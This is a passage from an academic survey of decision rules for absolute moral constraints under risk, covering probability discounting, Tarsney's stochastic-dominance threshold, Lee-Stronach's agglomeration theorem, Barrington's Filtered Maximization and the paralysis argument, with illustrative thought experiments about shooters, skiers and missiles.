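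Denying the minimum leads to strange results with larger numbers. Suppose the shooter knows of each of 1,000 skiers that he is guilty, although each is 1 percent likely to be innocent. By closure she knows that all 1,000 are guilty, yet the chance of this is about 0.004 percent. Timothy Williamson, whose *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) Isaacs cites, holds that a person's evidence consists of everything she knows. Whatever she knows then has a probability of 1 on her evidence, so a skier whose guilt she knows cannot be 1 percent likely to be innocent. This restores consistency but makes knowledge harder to have. If the shooter is aware that evidence like hers misleads people about once in a hundred times, she can hardly know that all 1,000 are guilty, so by closure there is at least one skier whose guilt she doesn't know.

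Another difficulty is that what people know may depend on what is at stake for them. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, argues that people can properly take whatever they know as given in every inquiry relevant to them. Since some things we usually know cannot properly be taken as given in every inquiry, he concludes that what we know depends partly on our interests. The truck driver might know that the fields are empty when a friend idly asks him about the harvest, but no longer know it when he is about to drive across them. This suits a constraint against harming, because people need better evidence to know something when lives depend on it.

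However, *Ties*, a later chapter of the same book, notes that a natural version of this theory leads to failures of closure. On this version, someone knows a fact only if taking it for granted would not change her preference between her options. Suppose the driver must cross two fields, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of hiding a child he would hit, and that he could telephone first, causing a delay as bad as the loss of 1/100,000 of a life. He should telephone, because the crossing puts about 4/100,000 of a life at risk. If he takes it for granted that either field alone is empty, he should still telephone because of the other. But if he takes it for granted that both are empty, the call is pointless. If this test were the only way his interests affected what he knows, he could know that each field is empty without knowing that both are. An absolutist who wants knowledge to solve the agglomeration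 problem therefore needs a theory of knowledge that avoids this result.

The rule also gives poor guidance to agents who know too little. Suppose a switchman must send a runaway train left or right, and a man is lying on one of the tracks, with a 99 percent chance that it is the right-hand one. The switchman doesn't know which track is clear, so the rule forbids both options and gives him no reason to prefer the left. He needs a further rule for cases where every option is forbidden. An obvious one is to choose the option with the lowest risk, but then his choice depends on probabilities again.

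Under the principle Tarsney reports, people don't gain freedom to act by staying ignorant, as they would under a rule that forbade only acts they know to be violations. A shooter who refuses to find out whether the skier is guilty may not shoot him. But the principle doesn't require her to find out. She may go home and let the ten die, even though a glance at the confession would have made it permissible to save them. Lee-Stronach cites Holly Smith's broader objection, also from 2014, that deontologists cannot, on their own principles, require people to gather more information before they act.

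Finally, because nobody can know something false, the rule can treat two people with the same evidence differently. Suppose two shooters read equally convincing confessions, one genuine and one a forgery that frames an innocent tourist. Only the first knows that her target is a murderer, so the rule permits only her to shoot, even though the second could not have discovered the forgery in time. A defender can say that the second shooter acted wrongly but is blameless. That is a reasonable description of what happened, but it would not have helped her decide what to do.

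### Nicholas Smith and Isaacs on negligible probabilities

Discounting treats any possibility below a set probability, such as 1 in 1,000, as if it could not happen, regardless of what the agent knows. Decision theorists became interested in this method because of the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the game ends on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to its expected value, because the prize doubles whenever the probability halves, so the expected value is infinite. Yet three quarters of games pay $4 or less, and nobody would give a fortune to play. Someone who ignores every outcome less likely than 1 in 1,000 ignores games of ten or more tosses and values the game at about $9.

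Nicholas Smith (not the Smith of the low-risk roulette cases) argued in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) that for any gamble there is some small probability below which a fully rational agent need not consider outcomes. He reasoned that making decisions is a practical activity, and that no practical activity can demand infinite precision, just as a carpenter who cuts a shelf to within a millimetre has made no mistake. The principle permits people to neglect improbable outcomes but doesn't require it, and the cut-off can differ from one gamble to another. It therefore doesn't settle whether any particular chance of killing someone is small enough to neglect.

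Isaacs replied in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016) that the proposal must either violate dominance reasoning or permit people to take arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Dominance is the rule that one should prefer an option that is at least as good as another in every case and better in some. To simplify, suppose the cut-off is fixed at 1 in 1,000. A machine picks a number from 1 to 10,000. If the number is 9,900 or lower, the gambler dies, in a slightly different way for each number. Otherwise he wins a dollar. Each particular death has a chance of 1 in 10,000, so he may neglect them all and play. A second machine pays a dollar on the same numbers, but its losing numbers all bring the same death, which is milder than any of the others. Whatever number comes up, the second machine is at least as good as the first. So he may apparently play the second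 machine too, and accept a 99 percent chance of death for a 1 percent chance of winning a dollar.

Smith replied the same year in *Infinite Decisions and Rationally Negligible Probabilities*. He questioned whether his view has this implication, which he thought depended on whether infinite decisions are legitimate, and he denied that the implication would be undesirable. Unlike a fixed cut-off, his flexible one can be set below 1 in 10,000 for the 10,000-number machine. But a constraint against killing needs to permit some acts and forbid others, and an absolutist who may always lower the cut-off still has to specify which acts are permitted.

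Ignoring small probabilities would let such an absolutist permit making toast and driving while still forbidding a substantial risk of killing, whatever the benefits. It would also help moderates with the problem that a 1 in 80 million chance of preventing human extinction could justify killing an innocent person. With a cut-off of 1 in a million, they could ignore that chance.

Others have tried to set an upper limit on the total value of small goods, so that preventing any number of headaches never outweighs saving a life, but preventing enough of them can outweigh a small risk to one. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023) argue in *Absolutism and its Limits* that this approach also faces many problems. Isaacs has thus opposed two of the main ways of making absolute priorities workable under risk.

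### How the harm is divided

Barrington devised the case of Boris and Doris, the commanders with the unreliable missiles, as an objection to discounting small probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.3 percent, Boris must take into account his 0.4 percent chance of killing 100 people, which would violate an absolute duty, so he may not fire. Doris has a 0.2 percent chance of killing 99 people and a 0.2 percent chance of killing 101. Both chances fall below the cut-off, so she ignores them, concludes that the missile will certainly work, and may fire.

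Lazar made a similar point with his firefighter, who could divide one danger into several. A discounter might reply that there is only one correct way to divide up the possibilities. Barrington notes that this would not help here, because Boris and Doris face different situations and each has described their own correctly. The example can also include any number of buildings. Suppose a missile had a 50 percent chance of going astray and would then be equally likely to hit any of 200 buildings, each with a different number of people inside. Each building would have a 0.25 percent chance of being hit, and the discounter would permit the test.

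The same problem arises in the St. Petersburg game. The discounter reached a price of $9 by separately ignoring games of exactly ten tosses, exactly eleven, and so on. But the chance that the game lasts ten tosses or more is 1 in 512, which is above the cut-off of 1 in 1,000. If the discounter treats these long games as one possibility, they count, and the game again has infinite value.

Risks to people divide up in the same way. Barrington mentions that Petra Kosonen endorsed discounting in 2021 to argue that a risk might be small enough to ignore for each person but too great to ignore for the group. For example, with a cut-off of 1 in 500,000, the landowner who dumps his chemical in the river may ignore the danger to each person downstream, though he will probably harm somebody. The discounter has to decide whether to apply the cut-off to the chance that a particular person is harmed or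 to the chance that anyone is. Absolutists divided over the same choice, with some applying a risk threshold person by person and others applying it to the total.

Discounters could lower the cut-off when a decision involves more possibilities, so that Doris's is half of Boris's and neither may fire. Barrington replies with a third commander, Morris, whose missile is slightly safer than theirs. Its chance of killing civilians is just under 0.3 percent, so he may fire. Suppose someone offers Morris a prize if the test succeeds, drawn at random from 400 different prizes. Each prize then has a probability of about 0.25 percent, so at the original cut-off he would ignore every possibility. If he lowers the cut-off far enough to take the prizes into account, he must also take the civilian deaths into account, and the offer of a prize has made it impermissible for him to fire.

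Lee-Stronach has proposed ignoring a possibility if it is much less likely than the most likely alternative, but this relative cut-off also faces a problem. Barrington imagines an act that is 99.8 percent likely to be safe and 0.2 percent likely to violate a duty. The violation is about 0.2 percent as likely as the safe outcome, so with a relative cut-off of 0.3 percent the agent may ignore it. If two equally likely safe outcomes replace the single one, the violation becomes about 0.4 percent as likely as either of them, and the agent must refrain even though the probability of a violation hasn't changed.

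The discounter does better by ignoring a fixed total amount of probability. Suppose commanders rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore the worst 0.3 percent. Boris is left with a 0.1 percent chance of killing 100 people. Doris ignores the whole chance of killing 101 and half the chance of killing 99, which leaves her with a 0.1 percent chance of killing 99. Neither may fire, and the number of buildings no longer matters. But the agglomeration problem remains. If Boris had two missiles, each with an independent 0.2 percent chance of going astray, he could test either one alone, but testing both would carry a risk of just under 0.4 percent, which he could not fully ignore.

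### What the discounter cannot compare

Even when everyone agrees on how to describe the possibilities, a discounter treats all ignored risks alike. Barrington describes a clinician who has an absolute duty not to kill patients but may ignore risks below 1 in 500,000. One in 100 million doses of a vaccine is defective and would be fatal. Adding a certain chemical turns the vaccine bright pink and makes it 100 times as dangerous, raising the risk to 1 in a million. Both risks are below the cut-off, so she may inject either version. If clinicians gave ten million patients the pink doses, they would kill about ten, whereas the original doses would probably kill nobody.

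The discounter might move the cut-off to a point between the two risks, say 1 in 50 million, whenever such a choice comes up. The clinician must then prefer the original vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the pink one. If a blue vaccine with a risk of 1 in a billion becomes available, the discounter must move the cut-off again, below 1 in 100 million, to recommend it over the original. But then the original vaccine's risk also counts, and the clinician must prefer no vaccine to the original. This violates the widely accepted principle that adding an option should not reverse someone's preference between the options she already had.

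Ignoring a small probability also means ignoring how bad the unlikely outcome would be. In Barrington's next case, a surgeon must choose between two brain implants for a patient with severe depression. Each has a 49.9 percent chance of being the only one that works, and there is a 0.2 percent chance that the patient would be paralysed whichever one is used. In that event, the second implant would at least cure her depression, and the first would not. The surgeon should obviously use the second. But if the surgeon ignores the 0.2 percent chance, the two implants seem equally good. Some discounters add a rule that one should always choose an option that is better in some cases and worse in none. That rule does not settle this case, because the first implant is better if the patient's genes suit it.

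A more general tie-breaker might work when discounting leaves two options exactly equal. The agent could compare them again, including every possibility and assigning finite values to deaths and injuries. She would then pick the original vaccine and the second implant. But exact ties are rare. If a pink dose cost a cent less than an original one, discounting would favor the pink dose, and the tie-breaker would not apply.

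Barrington's car example is the most serious for anyone concerned with catastrophes. The chance of hitting someone on the way to work is presumably small enough to ignore. Suppose the car contains a device that will detonate the world's nuclear warheads and destroy all life if the car hits anyone. Barrington thinks there should be some probability of hitting someone at which driving an ordinary car is permissible but driving this one is not. A discounter can't accept this, because driving either car is forbidden if the probability is above the cut-off, and driving both is equally permissible if it is below. With a 1 in a million chance of hitting someone, the expected loss is a millionth of a life for the ordinary car and about 8,000 lives for the other.

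A natural fix is to lower the cut-off as the outcome gets worse, as Nozick considered doing. The discounter could, for example, ignore a harm only if its probability multiplied by the number of deaths is below a hundred-thousandth. This permits driving the ordinary car but not the other one. However, if the same rule applies to benefits, moderates lose what made discounting attractive to them. A 1 in 80 million chance of saving 8 billion people saves 100 people in expectation, which is far too many to ignore, so it can again justify killing someone. If moderates instead keep a fixed cut-off for benefits and lower it only for harms, they need a reason why a tiny chance of causing extinction matters when an equal chance of preventing it doesn't. The distinction between doing and allowing harm might provide one.

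### Effects on other choices

Barrington also objects that ignoring a possibility for the sake of one decision distorts others. Suppose you have promised not to play the trumpet while your housemate Leonard is at home. Leonard sleeps at home on one randomly chosen night in the next 365, and your friend Jimmy wants to play tonight. If you may ignore probabilities below 1 in 350, you may play. Jimmy, a billionaire who always pays his debts, then offers you a bet. You win $1 billion if Leonard is at home and lose a cent if he isn't. The bet is worth about $2.7 million on average, but if you treat Leonard's presence as impossible, you will treat the bet as a certain loss of a cent.

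Barrington argues that it doesn't help to let the cut-off depend on the act, so that you ignore the 1 in 365 chance when deciding whether to play but count it when deciding whether to bet. Suppose Jimmy offers you a gold trumpet and a silver one, and playing the gold one also means accepting the bet. You should choose gold, since the two are otherwise equally good, but no cut-off makes gold the best choice. If you ignore the chance that Leonard is at home, gold looks a cent worse than silver. If you count it, you must also count the broken promise, which has infinite disvalue, so playing the gold trumpet becomes worse than not playing at all.

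People who act on what they know face a similar difficulty. Suppose Leonard has told you that he is working tonight, so you know he is out. If you may take everything you know as given, you should turn down the bet, which again seems absurd. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Vishnu Sridharan's *Two Faces of Rationality* (2020) addresses a puzzle of this sort: it seems rational to act on what one knows but irrational to take it for granted when deciding what to do. On a theory like Weatherson's, Jimmy's offer of the bet might mean that you no longer know Leonard is out. You may then accept the bet, but merely because Jimmy offered it, the principle Tarsney reports would forbid you to play the trumpet.

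The discounter's best reply is to ignore the small chance only when applying the constraint. The chance of breaking a promise is then too low for the constraint to forbid playing, while the chance of winning $1 billion still counts in favour of the gold trumpet. This cut-off applies to the probability that an act will violate a duty, and every possibility stays in the calculation. Barrington similarly suggests excluding acts that are too likely to violate a duty and choosing among the rest by expected value.

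## Decision rules designed for absolute constraints, 2017–2022

The most direct way to put a duty first under risk is to choose the act with the lowest expected violation of it, and to compare benefits only when two acts tie. Decision theorists call such a rule lexicographic, after the way dictionaries order words. An act's expected violation is the sum, over all possible violations, of each one's probability times its seriousness. Unlike assigning infinite disvalue to violations, this method ranks a smaller or less serious risk of a violation as better than a greater one.

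Suppose a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill 100 people, and there is a 30 percent chance that he is innocent. A woman with a rifle has three options. She can do nothing and let them die. She can fire at one of his skis, which would turn him onto a gentler slope and save 60 of them, but with a 10 percent chance of killing him. Or she can shoot him dead and save all 100. Her chance of killing an innocent man is zero if she does nothing, 3 percent if she fires at the ski and 30 percent if she shoots to kill.

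Under the lexicographic rule she must go home, and this would hold even if a million people were below and the chance of killing him were one in a billion. Barrington illustrates this problem with Gary, who could drive a safe car to work. Gary is slightly less likely to kill someone if he stays at home, so he must stay there every day, presumably until he starves. The rule always leaves some act permissible, so it doesn't strictly cause paralysis. But two acts rarely carry exactly the same risk, so benefits rarely affect which act is permissible. Lee-Stronach proposed in 2018 that agents also ignore sufficiently small probabilities. This lets Gary drive, but it brings back the problems of discounting.

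### Persons, things and a ceiling on benefits

Kant held that things have a price and can be replaced by something of equal value, whereas persons have a dignity that no price can match. Most challenges to his ethics concern tragic cases, in which respect for one person conflicts with respect for another. In *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Bjorndahl, London and Zollman (2017) considered a more ordinary conflict, between a material benefit and a risk to a person's dignity. For example, a shop that delivers its goods by lorry gains only money, but the lorry might kill a pedestrian.

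They proposed that some risks are morally insignificant, and that a Kantian may accept these for material gain without giving up her core commitments. It is difficult to explain what makes a risk insignificant. If the only reason is its small probability, the proposal faces the same objections as discounting small probabilities, and Barrington does count it among the theories that ignore small chances.

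In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach took a different approach, letting lesser goods add up, but only towards a ceiling. In Barrington's illustration, killing someone has a value of −10 million, and all the other good an act does can never be worth more than 1,000. The first benefits count almost in full, and each further benefit counts for less as the total approaches 1,000. A 1 in 10,000 risk of killing has an expected loss of 1,000, so no benefit can justify a higher risk. A benefit worth 20 can justify a risk of 1 in a million, which has an expected loss of 10. Gary may therefore drive to work, but no amount of good would justify a murder.

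However, the agglomeration problem returns. Suppose that saving ten people is worth 600 and saving twenty is worth 800, and that each of two skiers has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being innocent. Each shot has an expected loss of 500 and a benefit of 600, so either is permissible on its own. Shooting both has an expected loss of 1,000 and a benefit of 800, so it is impermissible.

Barrington's objection concerns absolutists who rank several duties. Suppose that the duty to save lives ranks above money, so its value has a higher ceiling. Saving one life is worth 1 million, saving any number of lives is worth at most 5 million, and a dollar is worth 1. Gary runs a charity that will save 5 million people if he goes to work. He can drive his usual car, or one that removes carbon from the air and so saves one more life but costs him an extra dollar. The first life uses up 1 million, which leaves 4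 million for the next 4,999,999 lives, or about 0.8 each on average. The extra life is worth less than that, so Gary should apparently take his usual car and keep the dollar.

Lee-Stronach's 2021 paper may have an answer. In it, the value of benefits diminishes "when they compete with rightness properties", that is, when the act that produces them may also wrong someone. If neither car is more likely than the other to kill anyone, one could say that nothing competes with the extra life and give it its full value. But then the same life has a different value whenever one option is slightly more dangerous.

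He also tries to explain why goods should lose value in this way. He finds in Kant and Frances Kamm the view that the worth of doing good depends on not doing certain wrongs. On this view, making society happy by torturing a child has little or no moral worth. This may explain why no benefit justifies a certain violation, but its implications for risk are less clear. Suppose there is an even chance that our plan leads us to torture a child. If it doesn't, we have wronged nobody, nothing cancels the benefits, and a large enough benefit would seem to justify the plan. Lee-Stronach could reply that taking such a chance is itself a wrong that reduces the value of the benefits. He would then have to say how much a given risk reduces it, which is a large part of what absolutists wanted a rule to settle.

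### Tarsney's threshold from stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2018) tried to derive a risk threshold from a principle that almost everyone accepts, that one should never choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The first ticket is better if the coin lands heads, and the second is better if it lands tails. But the tickets give the same chance of winning at least $1, and only the second gives any chance of winning $2, so the second dominates. Tarsney accepts the principle because, however good a dominated option might turn out to be, the other option is at least as likely to be at least that good.

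He applies this to the man who has tickets to a big game and may have promised to help a friend paint her house. The game is worth 20 to the man and an afternoon of painting is worth 5. As in Colyvan, Cox and Steele's model, keeping a promise counts as plus infinity and breaking one as minus infinity. Let *p* be the chance that the man made the promise. For each option and each possible result, the table gives the chance that the option turns out at least that well.

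| Result | Painting | Going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise (−∞) | 1 | 1 |
| A free afternoon spent painting (5) | 1 | 1 − *p* |
| A free afternoon at the game (20) | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| Keeping a promise (+∞) | *p* | 0 |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level except possibly the third, which is 20. He has a *p* chance of getting at least 20 if he paints and a 1 − *p* chance if he goes to the game. So if *p* is at least 50 percent, painting dominates and he must paint. If *p* is 49 percent, the game has a 51 percent chance of giving him at least 20 and painting only 49 percent, so he may go.

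The threshold changes if he is unsure how much he would enjoy the game. Suppose his team has a 1 in 3 chance of losing, and a loss would make the afternoon worse than painting. Then the game reaches 20 in only two thirds of the cases in which he never promised, and he must paint once it is 40 percent likely that he promised.

This argument answers the objection that any threshold is arbitrary, because the structure of the choice determines the threshold. It also avoids paralysis, because a small chance of an infinite loss doesn't make an option dominated. Catholic moral theologians once defended a similar rule, probabiliorism, which permits a morally risky act only if it is more likely to be permissible than not.

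The 50 percent threshold is far too high for serious wrongs. It is the same for a white lie as for punishing an innocent man, so a judge could convict someone who was 49 percent likely to be innocent. Tarsney replies that dominance gives only a lower bound, and that absolutists may add stricter rules on other grounds. He admits that this problem is hard to solve completely, because a rule that responds to both the probability and the seriousness of a violation starts to look like a constraint with a finite weight.

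The argument also relies on counting a kept promise as plus infinity, which is less natural for the constraint against killing. If the woman with the rifle goes home, she has refrained from shooting a man who may be innocent, but so has everyone else who didn't shoot him. If refraining is instead counted as neutral, shooting him has some chance of a better result than going home, since he might be guilty, so dominance forbids the shot only if he is certainly innocent.

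Even if refraining counts as plus infinity, dominance does not help the skier. Because he may be innocent, going home has a 30 percent chance of a result at least as good as saving 100 people from a guilty man, but shooting him has a 70 percent chance, so going home does not dominate shooting him. Firing at the ski does not dominate shooting him either, and nothing dominates the other two options, so she may do any of the three. Tarsney mentions the possibility that benefits then decide, in which case she should shoot him.

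Tarsney suggests that dominance may demand more in realistic cases. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), he describes Methuselah, who can choose an option that guarantees him at least 100 years of happy life or a gamble that will very probably give him less. Neither dominates the other. But if he also owns a box that will add an unknown amount of happy or unhappy life whichever he chooses, the possible results of the two options overlap, and Tarsney shows that the gamble can dominate. When applied to constraints, the same effect can push the threshold as close to zero as one likes. It can also lower the threshold for graver violations and raise it when keeping the duty requires a large sacrifice. Tarsney mentions these results in a note without developing them. Oddly, they imply that how much risk an agent may take of killing someone depends on how unsure the agent is about matters unrelated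 to the victim.

Tarsney addresses agglomeration with a principle he calls Minimalism, under which an agent compares options only within a single choice, and a series of choices is permissible if each choice in it is. He argues that this fits deontology, which forbids a person to lie today even to prevent themselves from telling five equally bad lies tomorrow, and so does not add up violations across occasions. Under Minimalism, a shooter who may shoot each of two skiers may shoot both, whatever the combined risk.

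The shooter may also kill both skiers with one bullet, provided she could have shot them separately. Tarsney compares this to a machine with four buttons. One tells a friend a white lie, one steals $1,000 from a corporation for charity, one does both and one does neither. Someone who presses the third button decides with one movement both whether to lie and whether to steal. If the shooter can only kill both skiers or neither, she faces one choice and the combined risk counts, so she is not permitted to shoot. Tarsney calls this difference extremely counterintuitive, but he thinks an absolutist has to draw an implausible line somewhere between permitting small risks and permitting certain killings, and that this is the least implausible place.

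### Lee-Stronach's theorem

Lee-Stronach showed that this difficulty arises whatever threshold is chosen. As noted in the discussion of the two skiers, no rule that judges each act without comparing it with the alternatives can permit some risks, forbid others and also treat equivalent acts alike.

The proof has three steps. First, the rule permits some risky acts and forbids others, so there must be a limit between them when acts are ranked by riskiness, however that is measured. Second, several permitted acts can be described as a single plan. If the moral features of each act do not depend on the others, the plan has only the moral features of its parts, so it is permissible too. Third, in a world with enough risky choices, some plan made of permitted acts will be as risky as an act the rule forbids, so the rule both permits and forbids that plan.

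Lee-Stronach's result assumes that the features of each act do not depend on the other acts. He leaves this assumption out of his first statement of the result and adds it in the appendix. Anyone who rejects it avoids the contradiction. He names Tenenbaum as an example, and Tenenbaum does hold that taking a dog to work every day is a different act from taking it once. Minimalism avoids the contradiction at another step, because the plan is never an option that the agent assesses for risk.

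A second result concerns forced choices. Suppose someone must choose between an act with a 10 percent chance of killing an innocent person and one with a 60 percent chance, and the two acts are otherwise equally good. Both probabilities are above the limit, so a rule applied to each act separately forbids both, even though the first act is less likely to kill and the second has no advantage over it.

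So the absolutist should compare options. Choosing the act with the highest expected moral value isn't enough, because if goods add up without limit, enough of them will outweigh any finite wrong and the constraint is no longer absolute. Lee-Stronach's proof leaves two options. The agent can rank rights and benefits on separate scales, as the lexicographic rule does, or she can put a ceiling on benefits. He shows that both rules satisfy all his conditions.

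But one of these conditions is weak, requiring only that a risky act be permissible in some situation. The lexicographic rule satisfies it because it lets the agent take the smallest risk when every option is risky, though it never lets a benefit justify a larger risk. The ceiling does let benefits justify risks. It avoids the contradiction by giving up the assumption that the value of one act is independent of the others, so the shooter may kill either of two skiers but not both.

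### Filtered Maximization

Barrington (2022) set stronger requirements for an absolutist's decision rule. The rule should forbid large risks of a violation whatever the benefits, but let benefits justify small risks. It should give more weight to more serious and more probable violations, and let some duties take precedence over others. Barrington argued that infinite disvalue, discounting and the ceiling each fail at least one of these requirements.

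Barrington's own rule, Filtered Maximization, has two stages. The agent first gives each act an expected "duty value", which measures only how far the act upholds or violates her duties, and discards every act whose duty value falls below a fixed limit. She then chooses the remaining act with the highest overall expected value, counting both benefits and possible violations.

If killing has a duty value of −10 million, breaking a promise −10,000, and the limit is −1,000, she may run up to a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing one person, a 1 in 20,000 risk of killing two, or a 10 percent risk of breaking a promise. Gary's safe car has a 1 in a million chance of killing someone, so its expected duty value is −10, and he may drive it. If a crash would also set off the world's nuclear weapons, the same chance gives an expected duty value of −80 billion, so he may not. A discounter with a fixed cut-off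 couldn't distinguish between these two cases.

When some duties outrank others, the agent repeats the first stage, once for the highest duties and once more for those and the next rank together. Duties of the same rank can still differ in strength. Kant refused to permit a lie even to a murderer looking for his victim. Barrington suggests giving a lie a duty value of −100 and betraying a friend to a murderer −100,000. One may then lie whenever telling the truth would have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying a friend to a murderer, but never merely to get good results.

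In the case of the woman with the rifle, suppose that killing an innocent person counts as −100, each life saved counts as 1, and the limit is −5. Going home has an expected duty value of 0, firing at the ski −3, and shooting the skier −30, so the filter removes shooting the skier. Firing at the ski is the better of the two remaining options, with an overall expected value of 60 − 3 = 57 against 0 for going home.

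| Option | Chance of killing an innocent man | People saved | Lexicographic rule | Stochastic dominance | Filtered Maximization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go home | 0% | 0 | Required | Permitted | Permitted |
| Fire at the ski | 3% | 60 | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted, and best |
| Shoot the skier | 30% | 100 | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

Only the filter gives the answer most people with absolutist sympathies would probably want. Without it, shooting the skier would be the best option, with an expected value of 100 − 30 = 70. However, Barrington treats every act that passes the filter as permissible and the best one as going beyond duty, so the woman may also go home and let 100 people die. An absolutist who finds this too lenient could add a lower-ranked duty of rescue.

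The filter judges each act by its own expected duty value, so Lee-Stronach's theorem applies to it. Suppose an identical skier threatens another 100 people on a second mountain. Firing at either man's ski has an expected duty value of −3 and passes the filter, but firing at both has a value of −6 and fails. None of Barrington's five requirements concerns combinations of acts, and in this respect the filter is a risk threshold with a better measure of risk. Like a threshold, it also has a sharp cutoff. If the bullet aimed at the ski were 20 percent likely to kill the skier, the expected duty value would be −6, and the filter would forbid the woman to fire no matter how many people were below.

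### Violations of the axioms of choice

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms can be described as maximising the expected value of some quantity. Each decision rule designed for absolutists either violates one of these axioms or accepts strange values.

The lexicographic rule violates Continuity. This axiom requires that if one result is better than a second, and the second better than a third, some gamble between the first and the third is better than the second. Gary thinks getting to work safely is better than staying at home, which is better than killing someone. But the lexicographic rule ranks staying at home above any gamble between the other two, however small the chance of killing. The rule with a ceiling satisfies all four axioms because it maximises an expected value, but it has the drawback of giving verdicts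 like the one about the extra dollar.

Filtered Maximization violates Independence, which says that if two options lead to the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect the choice between them. Suppose the limit is a 5 percent chance of killing. Both options go well 94 percent of the time, and both kill an innocent person 2 percent of the time. In the remaining 4 percent, the first leads to a disaster that violates no duty and the second kills an innocent person. The second option has a 6 percent chance of killing, so the filter removes it and the agent takes the first. If we leave out the 2 percent in which both options kill, the second option's chance of killing falls to 4/98, or about 4.1 percent, and both options pass. If the disaster is bad enough, the agent now takes the second. Barrington reasonably isn't worried by this, since nobody can tell whether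 a total is above a limit while leaving part of it out.

Violations of dominance are harder to accept in its simplest form, which forbids choosing an option that is worse in every circumstance. Barrington imagines pointing a revolver with 100 chambers, one loaded, at a woman called Amber. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger kills her, and not pulling it lets many other people die. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger only frightens her. An absolutist who knew the first chamber was loaded would not pull the trigger, because no benefit justifies a killing. An absolutist who knew it was another chamber would not pull it either, because there would be no reason to scare Amber. But if the absolutist doesn't know which chamber is loaded, the risk of killing Amber is only 1 percent, which passes the filter, so the absolutist should pull the trigger if enough lives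 are at stake.

Barrington sees arguments on both sides. It seems absurd to do what one would refuse to do if one knew the facts, whatever they turned out to be. On the other hand, suppose the deaths would occur if chamber 67 were loaded instead of chamber 1. Then the case is an ordinary one in which a 1 percent risk of killing averts a 1 percent risk of many deaths, and it is hard to see why the position of a bullet should change the verdict. An absolutist who accepts small risks for great benefits seems bound to accept the risk in both cases.

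Barrington also concedes that the rule can recommend tossing coins to decide whether to take a forbidden risk. Suppose 99 of the 100 chambers are loaded, and pulling the trigger will save many people if the empty chamber comes up. The rule forbids pulling it. But the agent could toss five coins and pull the trigger only if all five land heads. Her chance of killing Amber is then 0.99/32, or about 3.1 percent, which is within a 5 percent limit. If enough people would be saved, the rule recommends this plan. Barrington finds this hard to justify but doubts that any absolutist who lets benefits justify small risks can avoid it. The plan is also unstable. If the coins all land heads and the agent can still decide, her chance of killing Amber is 99 percent again, and the rule forbids her to pull the trigger.

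### Rounding the expected violation

The 2022 rule does not cover cases where the filter removes every option. Barrington notes this and mentions ranking the discarded acts lexicographically as one possible solution. Barrington's *Absolutist AI* (2023), a paper on absolute constraints for AI systems, proposes a successor that covers these cases. The agent rounds each act's expected violation, chooses the act with the smallest rounded figure, and breaks ties by unrounded expected value.

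If she rounds to the nearest ten, with a killing still counting as 100, going home and firing at the ski both round to 0. Expected value then breaks the tie in favor of firing at the ski. If her only options carried a 21 percent and a 24 percent chance of killing, both would round to 20 and the choice would depend on their benefits. Barrington thinks discounting views are implausibly extreme in demanding the smaller of two large risks, however much greater the benefits of the other option.

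Rounding also creates many thresholds where the filter had one. No benefit could justify choosing a 26 percent chance of killing over a 24 percent chance, because 26 rounds to 30 and 24 rounds to 20. Rounding does not make agglomeration easier to handle either. Firing at one ski has an expected violation of 3, which rounds to 0, but firing at two has an expected violation of 6, which rounds to 10, so the woman may save people on either mountain but not on both.

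## Ordinary acts with remote catastrophic effects, 2021–2024

Barrington's rules let Gary drive to work because he has only about a 1 in a million chance of killing someone on the way. That figure includes the people his car might hit, but not those who will die decades or centuries later in events that would never have happened if he had stayed at home. In *The Paralysis Argument*, a 2019 working paper published in a journal in 2021, MacAskill and Mogensen argue that there are a great many such people, and conclude that anyone who accepts the usual constraints against harming should try to do as little as possible.

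They think this conclusion is absurd and offer it as a reason to doubt the usual combination of non-consequentialist beliefs. Constraints that weaken as the probability of harm falls avoid the older paralysis problem, but the new argument threatens them too, because on that argument an ordinary act has a probability close to 1 of causing some death in the future.

### How a car trip changes who exists

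Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a person would never have existed if his parents had not conceived at about the time they did. One sperm out of about 200 million fertilises the egg, and a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one. A car on the road slightly delays or speeds up many other people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child that day.

A single trip may not alter a conception. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably done so if it changes the timing of 700,000 days in people's lives. They assume one child per person, so if people live 80 years, someone would conceive a child on about 24 of those days, and the estimate looks cautious. A trip that affects fewer days still has some chance of altering a conception, especially since a slight change to someone's day can also change their later days.

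Once a different child is born, she affects other people's journeys and marriages, and a growing share of each later generation exists because of the trip. Some of these people will kill others by accident. The average American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and about 3 in 1,000 accidents involve a death. So for every 100 motorists who exist because of Gary's trip, about one fatal accident will involve one of them. But other motorists would have existed in their place and had about as many accidents. The trip therefore causes many deaths and prevents about as many, and MacAskill and Mogensen think that each number might eventually reach the thousands or even the millions.

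### Why the deaths prevented do not cancel the deaths caused

A consequentialist can try to treat these deaths and rescues as cancelling out, and decide based on the value of getting to work. James Lenman argued in 2000 that our ignorance of remote effects is already a serious problem for consequentialists, because it leaves them with no idea what their acts are worth. MacAskill and Mogensen think defenders of constraints are worse off.

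In one thought experiment, a sealed box contains a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who shakes the box gets $1. If the total is below average, a life is saved, and otherwise someone is killed. Most defenders of constraints would refuse to shake the box. If the two results are equally likely and it takes 100 lives saved to justify one killing (an override level of 100), the reason against shaking the box weighs as much as 50 lives, while the reasons in favour amount to half a life and a dollar.

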